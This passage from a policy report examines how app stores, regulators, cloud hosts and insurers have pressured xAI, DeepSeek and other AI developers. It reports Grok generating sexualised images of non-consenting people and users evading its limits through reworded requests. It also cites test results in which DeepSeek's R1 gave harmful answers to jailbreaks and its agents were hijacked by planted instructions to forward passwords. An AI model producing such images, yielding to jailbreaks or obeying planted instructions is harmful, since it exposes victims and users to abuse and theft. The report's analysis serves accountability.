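On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying users. The separate Grok app still generated images for free, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. The next day, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem.

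Apple and Google defend their control over apps, in public and in court, by claiming that it keeps users safe. According to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators warned in their letter that doing nothing about X would undermine that claim. They also pointed out that the companies had quickly removed apps for reporting the whereabouts of immigration officers after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

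Apple made no public comment at the time. It replied to the senators on 30 January, and the reply came out in April, when NBC News obtained it. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* relay the sequence:

1. After receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, Apple found that both X and Grok broke its rules. It told their developers to plan better moderation.
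2. xAI submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. The developers submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but that Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. xAI made further changes, and Apple approved the next version as "substantially improved".

Apple's handling of Grok passes the remedy test more clearly than any government measure against DeepSeek. Apple named a fault and withheld approval until it was satisfied that the fault was fixed. The fault was also a safety problem, since people were using Grok to harm others.

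However, Apple applied a rule about taste, which forbids content that is "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy". Reviewers and senators can easily recognise a sexualised picture. Nothing in Apple's account suggests that it tested whether Grok would help someone write malware or plan an attack, which GSA staff and others had worried about.

Apple may have kept quiet because it was already in a dispute with Musk. X and xAI had sued it in August 2025, alleging that it favoured ChatGPT in the App Store, and a public removal would have given them a new grievance. Small developers can't usually expect weeks of private negotiation. But an immediate ban would have punished xAI without necessarily stopping people from making the same pictures on the website.

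### What the fix achieved

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then did not fulfil most requests for images of people in bikinis, but still made images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make revealing images in private.

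Grok's private chatbot was slow to improve. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters asked Grok to alter photographs and told it that the people in them did not consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a fall that could be due to chance in samples this small. Within days of the second round, Apple told the senators that Grok had substantially improved.

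By April, xAI's limits on sexualised images from Grok were working better, though not completely. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates large technology companies, reported in *Dangerous by Design* that the iPhone and Android versions of Grok both refused its requests to undress women in photographs. NBC News found dozens of new sexualised images in the same period, though far fewer than in January. Some users had learned to get round the limits by asking for towels, sports bras or skintight superhero costumes.

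Apple's review had made xAI fix the Grok app, but the Tech Transparency Project also found that xAI was still selling other developers access to a model that would produce images the Grok app now blocked. An iPhone app named Uncensored AI, from a developer in Tokyo, warned users that xAI might process their pictures. When the researchers uploaded a photograph of a clothed woman and asked for an image of her topless, the app produced one. The developer said he had no idea that Grok could produce "such extreme content", and tightened the app's settings.

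### Regulators acting at the same time

Apple was far from the only one pressing xAI that month.

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 9 | Three senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
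| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X announces its limits on images of real people |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 30 | Apple tells the senators that it has approved a new version of Grok |

MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* says Apple instigated xAI's changes. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the published parts of Apple's letter don't date the two rejections. xAI might have limited the tools on X anyway, with several governments investigating and two countries blocking the chatbot. Those blocks also depended on the company's conduct, and Malaysia restored access later in January after X added safeguards.

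Apple's own influence is easiest to see in the separate Grok app. The public outcry was about pictures on X, and X's announcement covered only X. Apple accepted the changes to X but still rejected the Grok app, which xAI had not changed. The app's refusals in April suggest that Apple's threat may have worked, although the European investigation and the prospect of lawsuits could also explain them.

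In November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia alleges that xAI left out safeguards that most large developers use, and that charging for the image tools "simply made that generation profitable". It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Apple cannot impose such fines, but it got the changes it wanted within a month, while the states took ten months to file.

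xAI denies tolerating the images. After NBC's report, X said that it strictly forbids users to undress real people and has extensive safeguards to stop them.

Much less is known about Google. It did not publish a reply to the senators, and iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* found none published by the senators either. Google kept Grok in its store throughout. It may have pressed xAI in private, as Apple did. It may also have benefited from Apple's pressure, since xAI can make changes on its own servers that affect Grok's responses for both iPhone and Android users.

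The stores could have used age ratings as a milder penalty. In January Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, judged Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after testing it with teenagers' accounts. Apple's store rated the app suitable from age 13, and Google's for teenagers. *X app age rating raised to 19+* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the X app's rating in South Korea's Google Play rose to 19 in June, after Grok's policy on adult content changed. Both stores still carried Grok in December.

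### The apps that stayed on sale

"Nudify" apps use AI to make people in photographs appear nude, and Apple and Google both forbid them in their app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* counted 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Each company removed more than two dozen after hearing from the researchers and CNBC.

In April the researchers searched both stores for terms such as "undress" and "deepfake" and tested the first ten apps from each search. Of the 46 apps in Apple's store, 18 could produce images of a woman naked or barely clothed, as could 20 of the 49 on Google Play. Both companies were selling advertisements for some of these apps. The apps had made more than $122 million, and 31 had age ratings that allowed children to use them. Apple then removed 15 and Google removed seven.

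Pressure on app stores continued over the following months. In July San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026). In October the Tech Transparency Project set up accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and gained access to 135 nudify apps. Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate intimate images without consent. In November Apple removed 19 apps that had hidden their deepfake tools from its reviewers, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

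The October report put the 135 apps' revenue at $3.9 billion. This is what the apps took in, though *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) treats it as money Apple and Google made. People also use many of the apps for ordinary photo editing. Apple and Google do keep a commission on sales, which gives them a financial reason to act slowly.

Small developers can also evade app store enforcement in ways that xAI cannot. According to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), a common trick is to pass the review with an innocent app and add the undressing tool afterwards. A developer who loses one app can also return with another under a new name. The threat of removal is more effective against xAI because it has a single famous product that it cannot replace this way. The stores' record in 2026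 also suggests that they act mainly when a journalist, researcher or official gives them a list of apps.

On 25 November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, an app with 11 million monthly users that lets people chat with AI characters, from its App Store. Apple cited sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026). Sorace's *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (2026) adds that the removal was worldwide and followed reports that the characters had sent sexual messages to children.

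Talkie's developer is MiniMax, a Shanghai company that also trains its own models. Apple's reason would apply equally to an American app, so on paper the removal passes the country test. But xAI got several chances to fix Grok, and it isn't known whether MiniMax got any before Apple removed Talkie. Apple may have considered sexual messages to children more urgent, or it may find it easier to be strict with a company that has less power to fight back.

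### DeepSeek's removal from app stores

Data protection regulators acted against DeepSeek's app in countries where the public could download it.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this reply wholly unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data.

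South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a more cooperative approach. DeepSeek admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and on 15 February it suspended new downloads on the commission's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The app returned to the stores on 28 April.

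Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful or withdraw the app. DeepSeek did neither. In June, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms to examine such reports and decide what to do. Kamp would have had trouble collecting a fine from DeepSeek because it had no office in the EU, but regulators could enforce European law against Apple and Google.

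| Country | Legal ground | Effect in the stores | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | EU data protection law, after DeepSeek denied that it applied | App disappeared | The order set no end date, and no lifting is publicly known |
| South Korea | Korean privacy law, over transfers without consent | No new downloads for ten weeks | DeepSeek changed its data practices |
| Germany | EU data protection law, over transfers to China | Apple and Google had to review the app | Neither company announced a removal |

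South Korea's suspension shows that DeepSeek will change its conduct when a regulator tells it what to change and complying gets it into app stores. Those changes did not affect how the model answers dangerous requests. Neither did the clearer warnings that DeepSeek promised Italy's competition authority, which had investigated it for failing to tell users that the chatbot can invent facts. The authority closed that case around the turn of 2026, after DeepSeek made the promise.

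### Which clouds carry the models

Cloud platforms rent out computers and, increasingly, access to models that run on them. An Amazon customer can pay to use a Chinese model on the same bill as its data storage. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 on 29 January 2025 and Amazon added it on 30 January, just before Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices. By early 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offered versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

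xAI sells access to its main Grok models and, unlike DeepSeek, does not give away their weights. Microsoft began selling Grok 3 in May 2025 and Oracle in June, when neither Amazon nor Google offered it. Cloud providers therefore have more influence over xAI than over DeepSeek. xAI would lose sales if Microsoft dropped Grok, whereas DeepSeek would lose only some publicity if Microsoft dropped R1, which anyone may host without paying DeepSeek.

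Microsoft has used some of that influence. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the day after its Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages. Microsoft at first offered the model only to selected customers while it ran safety tests, and The Verge reported that the early results were bad. Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all its cloud customers at the end of September, the week after GSA began selling the model to federal agencies. Even then, Microsoft warned in its catalogue that Grok 4 did worse on safety and jailbreaking tests than other models it sold directly. This delay of over two months is the clearest known case of a large cloud provider restricting one of these four developers' models for safety.

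Microsoft also tells its customers more about safety than most sellers do. In June 2025 it said it would add safety to the rankings in its model catalogue, which already covered quality, cost and speed. The tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests and how much knowledge it has that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Buyers can therefore compare developers on safety without relying on the developers' own claims, but models that score poorly stay on sale.

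By default, Microsoft screens prompts and answers for hatred, violence, sexual content and self-harm on the models it hosts. Amazon sells a comparable service, Guardrails, and strongly recommended it to customers using R1, but they have to set it up themselves. Google offers a screening product that customers can add. All three companies forbid illegal and abusive uses in their terms, which bind customers but not the models' developers.

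Brad Smith explained at a Senate hearing why Microsoft bars its staff from using DeepSeek's app, and said the company had also kept the app out of the Windows store. But Microsoft was hosting DeepSeek's R1 model, and Smith said it had been able to change the model to remove harmful side effects. He did not describe the changes.

Microsoft published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 in April 2025. It had trained the model on subjects that DeepSeek's version avoided and on roughly 110,000 safety examples, and reported that the new version gave fewer harmful answers. DeepSeek's original remained available alongside it.

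### What changes when an American company runs the model

Businesses that use Chinese models often choose an American host to keep their data at home. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The host copies DeepSeek's published weights onto its own servers, for example in Virginia.
2. A customer's prompt goes to those servers, and the model produces its answer there. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot contact anyone by themselves, so DeepSeek receives nothing unless other software sends it.
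3. Any record of the conversation belongs to the host or the customer. If Chinese officials ordered DeepSeek to hand it over, DeepSeek would have nothing to give them.
4. The numbers are the same ones that DeepSeek uses, so the model has the same trained habits. If it readily explains how to write malware in Hangzhou, it will do so in Virginia.
5. The host or the customer can filter the prompts and answers, or retrain the model. If neither does, the weak safeguards reach users unchanged.

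The first three steps answer the objection behind Italy's order and Germany's complaint. They do nothing about the safety problems that CAISI found.

Filters help, but they have to be very good to make up for a weak model. In CAISI's jailbreaking test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for the American models. If a host's filter blocked 80% of R1-0528's harmful answers, the rate would fall to about 19%, still more than twice that of the American models. To match them, the filter would have to block over 91% of the harmful answers without stopping so much legitimate work that customers switch it off.

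An ordinary content filter would also miss some dangers, including the planted instructions that hijacked DeepSeek's agents in CAISI's tests. An instruction to forward a password contains no hatred, violence or sex. To block it, the company that builds the agent has to limit what the agent can open and send.

Moving the model off the developer's servers can even remove a protection. A developer that runs its own service can notice when someone repeatedly tries to produce malware and close the account. DeepSeek cannot do that for copies running elsewhere. A cloud platform can monitor for abuse instead if it keeps enough records to detect it, but some customers will dislike that record-keeping for the same reason they avoided DeepSeek's servers. No cloud platform monitors a criminal who runs the weights on a private computer.

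## Insurance

When a company's AI product harms someone, the company's insurer may have to pay. The insurer therefore has a reason to care which model the company uses, and could charge more if the model's developer is careless. So far, American insurers have mainly prepared exclusions that let them refuse to pay for losses involving generative AI, regardless of who developed it. A few specialist insurers test AI products before covering them. There is no public evidence that an insurer has led DeepSeek, xAI or another challenger to make a model safer.

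### How an insurer can change conduct

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, examined factory boilers before it insured them and kept examining them afterwards. A factory owner with a badly maintained boiler had to repair it, pay more or go without cover. An insurer could do much the same with an online shop whose chatbot can issue refunds.

| Step | What the insurer could do | What it needs |
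|---|---|---|
| Assess | Estimate how often the chatbot will cause a loss, and how large | Records of past losses |
| Price | Charge more if the model is easy to hijack | A way to tell safer models from less safe ones |
| Attach conditions | Require a person to approve refunds above $500 | Conditions that prevent losses and that it can check |
| Inspect | Attack the chatbot every few months | Skilled testers and access to the system |
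| Refuse | Decline the shop until it changes its model | A customer that has to insure |

Insurers sometimes enforce their conditions. In 2022 Travelers, a large American insurer, asked a court to cancel a customer's policy covering computer crime. The customer had said it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but an attack showed that it had done so only partly. The customer agreed to give up the policy.

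An insurer's refusal to provide coverage is a weaker threat for AI than for boilers or cars. The law requires drivers to have insurance, and landlords and clients often require companies to carry general liability insurance. But American law does not generally require companies to insure against harm caused by their AI, so a company refused coverage can still deploy its model uninsured.

### The exclusions

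For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because no exclusion mentioned AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements, which are additions that change what a policy covers. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel.

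| Form | What it removes, if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel or invasion of privacy) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports that all three exclusions define generative AI as any machine-based system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses", which covers Claude, Grok and DeepSeek equally.

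The words "arising out of" also make the exclusions broad. If a builder uses a chatbot for only one estimate on a job, and that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. The law firm Lathrop GPM adds that it makes no difference whether the company built or bought the AI.

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 state records of generative-AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force, and every state except Minnesota had at least one. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents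 by April.

These figures do not support that headline. A record in force means an insurer may use the exclusion in one state, not that any customer's policy contains it. One insurer can also create dozens of records by filing in many states. In *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, the Big “I” reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative-AI filings in the first months of the year, and calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that insurers may save for risky customers.

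Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Claims Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as still silent on AI. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but his company stood to gain if they did.

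Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies that protect directors and professionals from lawsuits over their decisions and advice. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, the exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That definition could include a spam filter if read literally. The exclusion also applies to claims that a company failed to notice AI-generated material from someone else.

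Lathrop GPM lists inadequate training, policies and controls for AI among the matters that absolute exclusions can remove from coverage. A company with excellent controls gets the same exclusion as a company with none. An insurer that wanted to encourage good controls would instead cover companies that have them.

Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that, without them, an insurer worried about AI might refuse to cover a customer at all. That is a fair point for the customer, who keeps cover for fires and falls. Jones Day also expects policyholders to fight the exclusions, because courts generally read exclusions narrowly. No leading court decision has yet settled how broadly the AI exclusions apply.

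A blanket AI exclusion applies to American and Chinese models alike, but it gives developers no reason to improve because a safer model is still excluded. It affects deployers first, since they hold the policies. If they respond by using less AI of every kind, careful developers lose sales along with careless ones.

The Big “I” reports a prediction by Insuraviews, which analyses insurers' filings, that some future exclusions will not apply to AI use that a company discloses and can audit. That would reward deployers for keeping good records, but it would put pressure on developers only if insurers also examined which model the deployer used.

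### What a difference in premiums would do

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can choose between two equally capable models. The careful developer's model costs $60,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million claim. The careless developer's model costs $30,000 a year and has a 5% yearly chance of causing the same claim. The expected losses are $10,000 and $50,000 a year. The insurer charges one and a half times the expected loss to cover its costs and profit.

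| Situation | Yearly cost with careful developer | Yearly cost with careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Premium depends on the model | $60,000 + $15,000 = $75,000 | $30,000 + $75,000 = $105,000 |
| Same premium for both models | $60,000 + $45,000 = $105,000 | $30,000 + $45,000 = $75,000 |
| AI excluded, company cannot tell the risks apart | $60,000 + $30,000 = $90,000 | $30,000 + $30,000 = $60,000 |
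| AI excluded, company knows the risks | $60,000 + $10,000 = $70,000 | $30,000 + $50,000 = $80,000 |

When the premium depends on the model, the careless developer loses the sale, although its model costs half as much as its rival's. Giving the model away would only reduce the customer's total cost for the model and insurance to $75,000, the same as with the rival. But if the developer cut the risk from 5% to 2%, the premium would fall to $30,000 and the total to $60,000, and the developer would win the customer back without lowering its price.

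Charging every AI user the same premium removes the incentive to choose a safer model, and the careless developer wins customers by charging less. If insurers exclude all AI losses, the company using the model bears them itself. A company that knows the risks then chooses the safer model, so an exclusion can make it more careful than flat-rate insurance would. But few companies can measure the difference between a 1% risk and a 5% risk, and a company that assumes 3% for both models chooses the cheaper one.

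An insurer could use claims from many companies to set a premium for each model, which most customers cannot do. If the premium for its models were high, even DeepSeek, which earns nothing from the free copies, would lose users and some of its reputation.

An insurer can also put legal pressure on a developer, because after paying a claim it can usually sue whoever caused the loss. It is more likely to recover money this way from xAI than from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's licence for R1 disclaims every warranty, and an insurer that won in an American court would still have to collect the money from a company in Hangzhou.

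### Why the premiums are hard to set

Insurers set car premiums using data from millions of past accidents, but they have far fewer AI claims to work with. Suppose an insurer covers 20 companies that use the careful developer's model and 20 that use the careless developer's, with the risks in the example above. After a year, there is about a 43% chance that the careless developer's customers will have made no more claims than the careful developer's. With 100 companies in each group, that chance falls to about 6%. By the end of that year, both developers will probably have replaced their models, so the insurer's data will describe models that are no longer sold.

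Claims data are even less useful for rare disasters. If a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone cause a catastrophe, an insurer would learn almost nothing about that risk from decades of uneventful use. It would have to rely on existing tests for dangerous capabilities, but nobody has shown how to convert a score on those tests into a yearly probability of loss.

Many losses may also occur at once. Lyons describes a factory whose miscalibrated AI inspection system passes an entire defective production run, so one mistake leads to thousands of claims. A fault in a widely used model could similarly lead to claims across many companies.

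Correlated claims can severely affect an insurer even when the average loss stays the same. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay about $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If every company uses the same model and one fault would hit them all, the average is still $10 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. At $15 million a year in premiums, it would need about 67 years to collect $1 billion.

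The risk that one model causes losses for many policyholders at once could distort the pressure insurance puts on developers. To limit that risk, an insurer might charge more to cover use of the most popular model, even if it were the safest, and less to cover a competitor's model that few of its other policyholders used. Premiums would then reflect a developer's market share as well as its conduct.

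EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that insurers may struggle to tell whether AI was involved in a loss, for example when a criminal might have used it to write malware. Better disclosure rules would help, since an insurer could then learn from incidents that did not affect its own customers.

### Cover that depends on testing

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), co-founded by Anthropic's first product hire, sells the closest thing to safety-based AI insurance. It raised $40 million to combine insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes requirements on catastrophic misuse. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that setting a premium serves as a safety audit, because the underwriter has to price the risk of jailbreaks, false answers and data leaks. He also says that an agent can't be deployed if it can't be insured.

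Companies' behaviour does not support that last claim. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Yet companies are deploying agents widely. Kenneally also says that standard cyber security controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a product to sell, but the claim is plausible because encryption and strong passwords don't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

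To certify an agent under AIUC-1, auditors review the seller's policies, and testers try to make the product leak data, invent answers, produce harmful material or misuse the tools it controls. The testers repeat these tests during the year. This process is much closer to a safety examination than a SOC 2 report is, because it tests what the AI does.

AIUC-1 certifies the finished agent, not the model inside it. A seller could pass by adding good filters to a weak model, which would give the model's developer no reason to improve it. If the weak model made the tests much harder to pass, the seller might switch to a better one, which would put some pressure on the developer. The standard also calls for sellers to vet their model suppliers, mainly on data handling, security and legal compliance.

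ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification. The announcement is also advertising, and one buyer is little evidence of the market's size.

Other insurers test for different faults. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has covered AI sellers' performance guarantees since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, assesses a model and pays if it later performs worse than expected. When it launched the cover in 2025, it gave the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The cover would not pay out for a model that had always been prone to helping criminals, because the model would not have deteriorated.

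Testudo, whose co-founder predicted the rush to exclusions, covers companies that build other developers' generative AI into their operations, including for injuries caused by relying on an AI's answers. The Big “I” reported before the launch that Testudo would not require invasive, time-consuming audits. Customers will welcome that, but an insurer that inspects less has less information for rewarding safer choices. Testudo also declined to insure AI developers or companies that modify their models, so it had no direct power over either.

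Established insurers have begun to add AI cover to existing policies. In September 2026 the London insurer CFC followed its competitor Beazley in covering AI explicitly (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). CFC added the cover to an intellectual property policy, where the main risk is a lawsuit over copying. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, finds that cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover for AI losses, especially from deepfake fraud and AI-assisted attacks. Those policies protect a company from criminals who use AI, and such attacks may be unrelated to the model the company chose.

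It is not publicly known whether any of these insurers charges more for a product built on Grok or DeepSeek than for the same product built on Claude. If none does, AI insurance can make deployers more careful without changing how developers compete on price.

### How the developers are insured

The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance. Dey (2025), citing a Financial Times report, wrote that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. One person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. An Aon executive said the insurance sector broadly lacked enough capacity to cover model providers.

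Even the higher figure is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright case in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover all of that settlement. Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed uncapped indemnities and rising costs for insuring its directors and officers. An insurer worried about these bills would look first at where the training data came from, not at whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

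OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money in a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. Fenwick notes that captives can cover what ordinary insurers exclude. But the developer owns the captive, so the captive cannot threaten to withdraw or refuse cover against the developer's wishes. A captive may encourage a developer to measure its risks, but the developer does not have to satisfy any outsider with the results.

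Anthropic warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, or the whole insurance industry, could cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company was worried about insurers' expertise as well as their ability to pay. A prospectus is supposed to list whatever might go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast, but it agrees with what Aon said a year earlier.

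Policy limits weaken an insurer's incentive to reduce the harm from the worst disasters. If a policy covers at most $300 million, the insurer pays $300 million whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It has a reason to make the accident less likely, but no financial reason to stop a $1 billion accident from becoming a $1 trillion one.

Less is known about the challengers' insurance. SpaceX, which owns xAI, does not typically insure its satellites, payloads or rockets, according to a Moneywise report citing its prospectus. This does not show what cover it has for Grok, but a company willing to bear the loss of a rocket may not be swayed by an insurer's refusal. American insurers have even less leverage over DeepSeek, which can keep publishing models without buying cover from them.

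### Insurers as private regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can do a regulator's job. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can often control risky conduct better than the government can. Insurers see claims from thousands of customers, can adjust a price where an official can only permit or forbid, and lose money if they misjudge a risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied a decade later that insurers' power to regulate is much more limited than this theory suggests.

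There are good reasons to doubt that insurers will make AI developers safer. If an insurer spends heavily on learning how to prevent losses, its competitors may copy what it learns. It can often protect itself more cheaply by raising prices, lowering coverage limits or excluding the risk. It also cares only about losses that someone can claim for, so a harm does not affect the premium if nobody can trace it to the model or no court would award damages for it.

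Cyber insurance provides some evidence on both sides of the question of whether insurers make their customers safer. In its early years, insurers competed for customers with fairly short questionnaires and had little reliable data. Then ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, made cyber policies much less profitable. By the end of 2021, many American companies were paying about twice as much to renew. Insurers also began to require multi-factor authentication and secure backups, and many companies adopted them to get cover.

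Insurers eventually changed their customers' conduct, but only after learning from heavy losses which precautions to demand. EconoFact also credits regulation, which became more active after a cyberattack shut down a major American oil pipeline in 2021. The pressure fell mostly on the companies that used software. A software maker's own premiums did not usually rise when flaws in its product let attackers in, which suggests that deployers' insurers may not discipline AI developers either.

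Nuclear power is the better precedent for losses too large to insure. In the 1950s, private insurers pooled their money and could still offer only $60 million of cover per plant, far less than a serious accident might cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy that cover, provided up to $500 million more from the government, and capped the industry's liability at the sum of the two.

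Congress later made the industry responsible for most of the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, even if a competitor caused the accident. These contributions bring the total available to about $16 billion.

That gives the operators a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them in private. A mutual insurer that the operators own considers those grades when it sets premiums for covering damage to the plants, so safety inspections affect what an operator pays, and the operator can fix the faults they find.

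It is hard to say how much of the industry's later improvement came from insurance, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting the plants and could shut them down. The liability cap may have weakened operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents, since they would not pay for damage above the cap.

A similar scheme for AI could require the largest developers to insure and to share the cost of one another's disasters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would each have a financial interest in the others' testing. Congress could enforce this against companies that sell in the US, but a developer abroad that publishes free weights has no licence to lose and may never pay into the pool. American developers would reasonably object to paying for accidents that began with that developer's model.

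Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages reflecting the larger risk. If developers also had to insure against those damages, insurers would have claims data and a reason to test for catastrophic risks. Courts would have to estimate how close each incident came to catastrophe, an estimate insurers now find too hard to make.

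## How the pressured developers have responded

Developers have changed most readily when someone identified a specific fault and blocked a sale or an app until they fixed it, though those fixes have been narrow. xAI has published much more about safety since 2025, but mostly close to legal deadlines that also applied to its rivals. The Chinese developers have published some safety tests, but their known changes for foreign customers mainly concern data.

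A developer under pressure can fix the fault, publish more about safety, reach customers another way or ignore the complaint.

| Response | Dated example | Did it make the model safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | January 2026: xAI limits sexualised images while Apple is holding back the Grok app | Yes, against one kind of harm |
| Publish more about safety | September 2025: DeepSeek publishes safety tests of its R1 model | Not by itself |
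| Reach customers another way | July 2025: Z.ai releases GLM-4.5 with open weights, so foreign companies can run it themselves | No |
| Ignore the complaint | May 2025: DeepSeek neither changes its data transfers nor withdraws its app when Berlin's regulator asks | No |

The US government added Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025, restricting American exports to the company. Z.ai later released GLM-4.5 openly, but it may have done so for reasons other than the listing, since its Chinese competitors were also releasing models openly.

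DeepSeek ignored Berlin only weeks after it had complied with South Korea, where, unlike in Germany, new downloads had stopped until it did.

### xAI's safety documents

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to disclose how they assess their models' risks (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. xAI's draft framework, dated the same day, covered only future models that the company had not yet begun to develop, so it excluded every version of Grok then in use (xAI, 2025). The company promised to update the draft within three months but took more than six.

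| Date | Pressure or deadline | What xAI did |
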